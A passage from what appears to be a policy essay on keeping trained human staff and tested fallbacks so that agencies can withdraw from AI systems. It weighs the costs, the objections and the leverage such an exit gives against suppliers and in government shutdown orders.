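A more troubling objection is that practice can harm people whom the AI would have spared. In the randomised colonoscopy trial that Sánchez described, AI raised the detection rate by 14.4 percentage points. If that gain held generally, doing 1,000 examinations without AI for practice would leave about 144 patients with growths that a doctor using AI would probably have found. Those patients would bear a risk so that other people could be safer in an emergency that may never happen.

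Often the organisation can avoid this harm by having the AI check the work afterwards. A doctor can examine the bowel unaided while the AI records what it would have marked, then look again before the patient leaves. The agency can have the AI check its cadre's decisions before posting them. Driving mistakes can't be corrected afterwards, and Singh and colleagues cite research in which Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Drivers should therefore practise in a simulator, or the fallback should be to make fewer journeys. The organisation should add any remaining harm to the yearly cost. If the cadre's 2,400 extra mistakes a year went uncorrected and cost claimants $1,000 each, the cadre would cost $6.4 million a year and break even at a 1.6% chance of withdrawal.

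The third objection is that a fallback encourages more delegation. *Policy myopia* makes a similar argument about formal channels for contesting an AI's decisions, which it calls "legitimacy laundering": an institution that appears to listen to objections finds it easier to delegate more. An untested exit plan could have the same effect, because a minister can point to it when asked what happens if the AI fails.

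Even a real fallback could do this. If the cadre halves the cost of a withdrawal, but the agency then takes risks with the AI that double the chance of one, the average loss is $16 million again. A regulator could limit the problem by letting an organisation delegate only as much as it has shown in a drill that it can take back within a set time. Some extra delegation may also be beneficial, since an agency that can recover quickly can reasonably try things that would otherwise be reckless.

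### What an exit is worth before anyone uses it

The break-even calculation counts only savings after a withdrawal, but a credible exit also changes how others treat the agency. Suppose its supplier raises the fee. Over ten years, leaving without a cadre would cost the agency $800 million in lost service plus $400 million in wages, so staying would be better at any fee up to about $97 per claim. With a cadre, that limit falls to about $64.

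Both figures are far above the present $1, so a second supplier would protect the agency's budget much better than the cadre would. The cadre matters more in disputes that a second supplier cannot settle, such as when every model has the same fault. Perez compares AI with aircraft. Airlines do not build their aeroplanes, but they can challenge a manufacturer with some independence because they have their own engineers and flight data. Organisations that use AI rely mostly on the developer's account of its model. Caseworkers who can decide claims themselves would give the agency its own evidence, and the supplier would know that the agency could act on it.

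The same applies to a government that wants to stop a developer. Sienicki and Sienicki note that retained expertise and tested fallbacks make interrupting a system less disruptive. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to suspend or shut down a system after a serious incident. If hospitals and benefits offices had no other way of working, the Secretary would hesitate to use that power, and the developer would know about that reluctance.

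Making exit easier also makes a mistaken order easier to give. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the weakness that prompted the government's order was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez would require an emergency order to state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the government renews it, and be open to prompt review.
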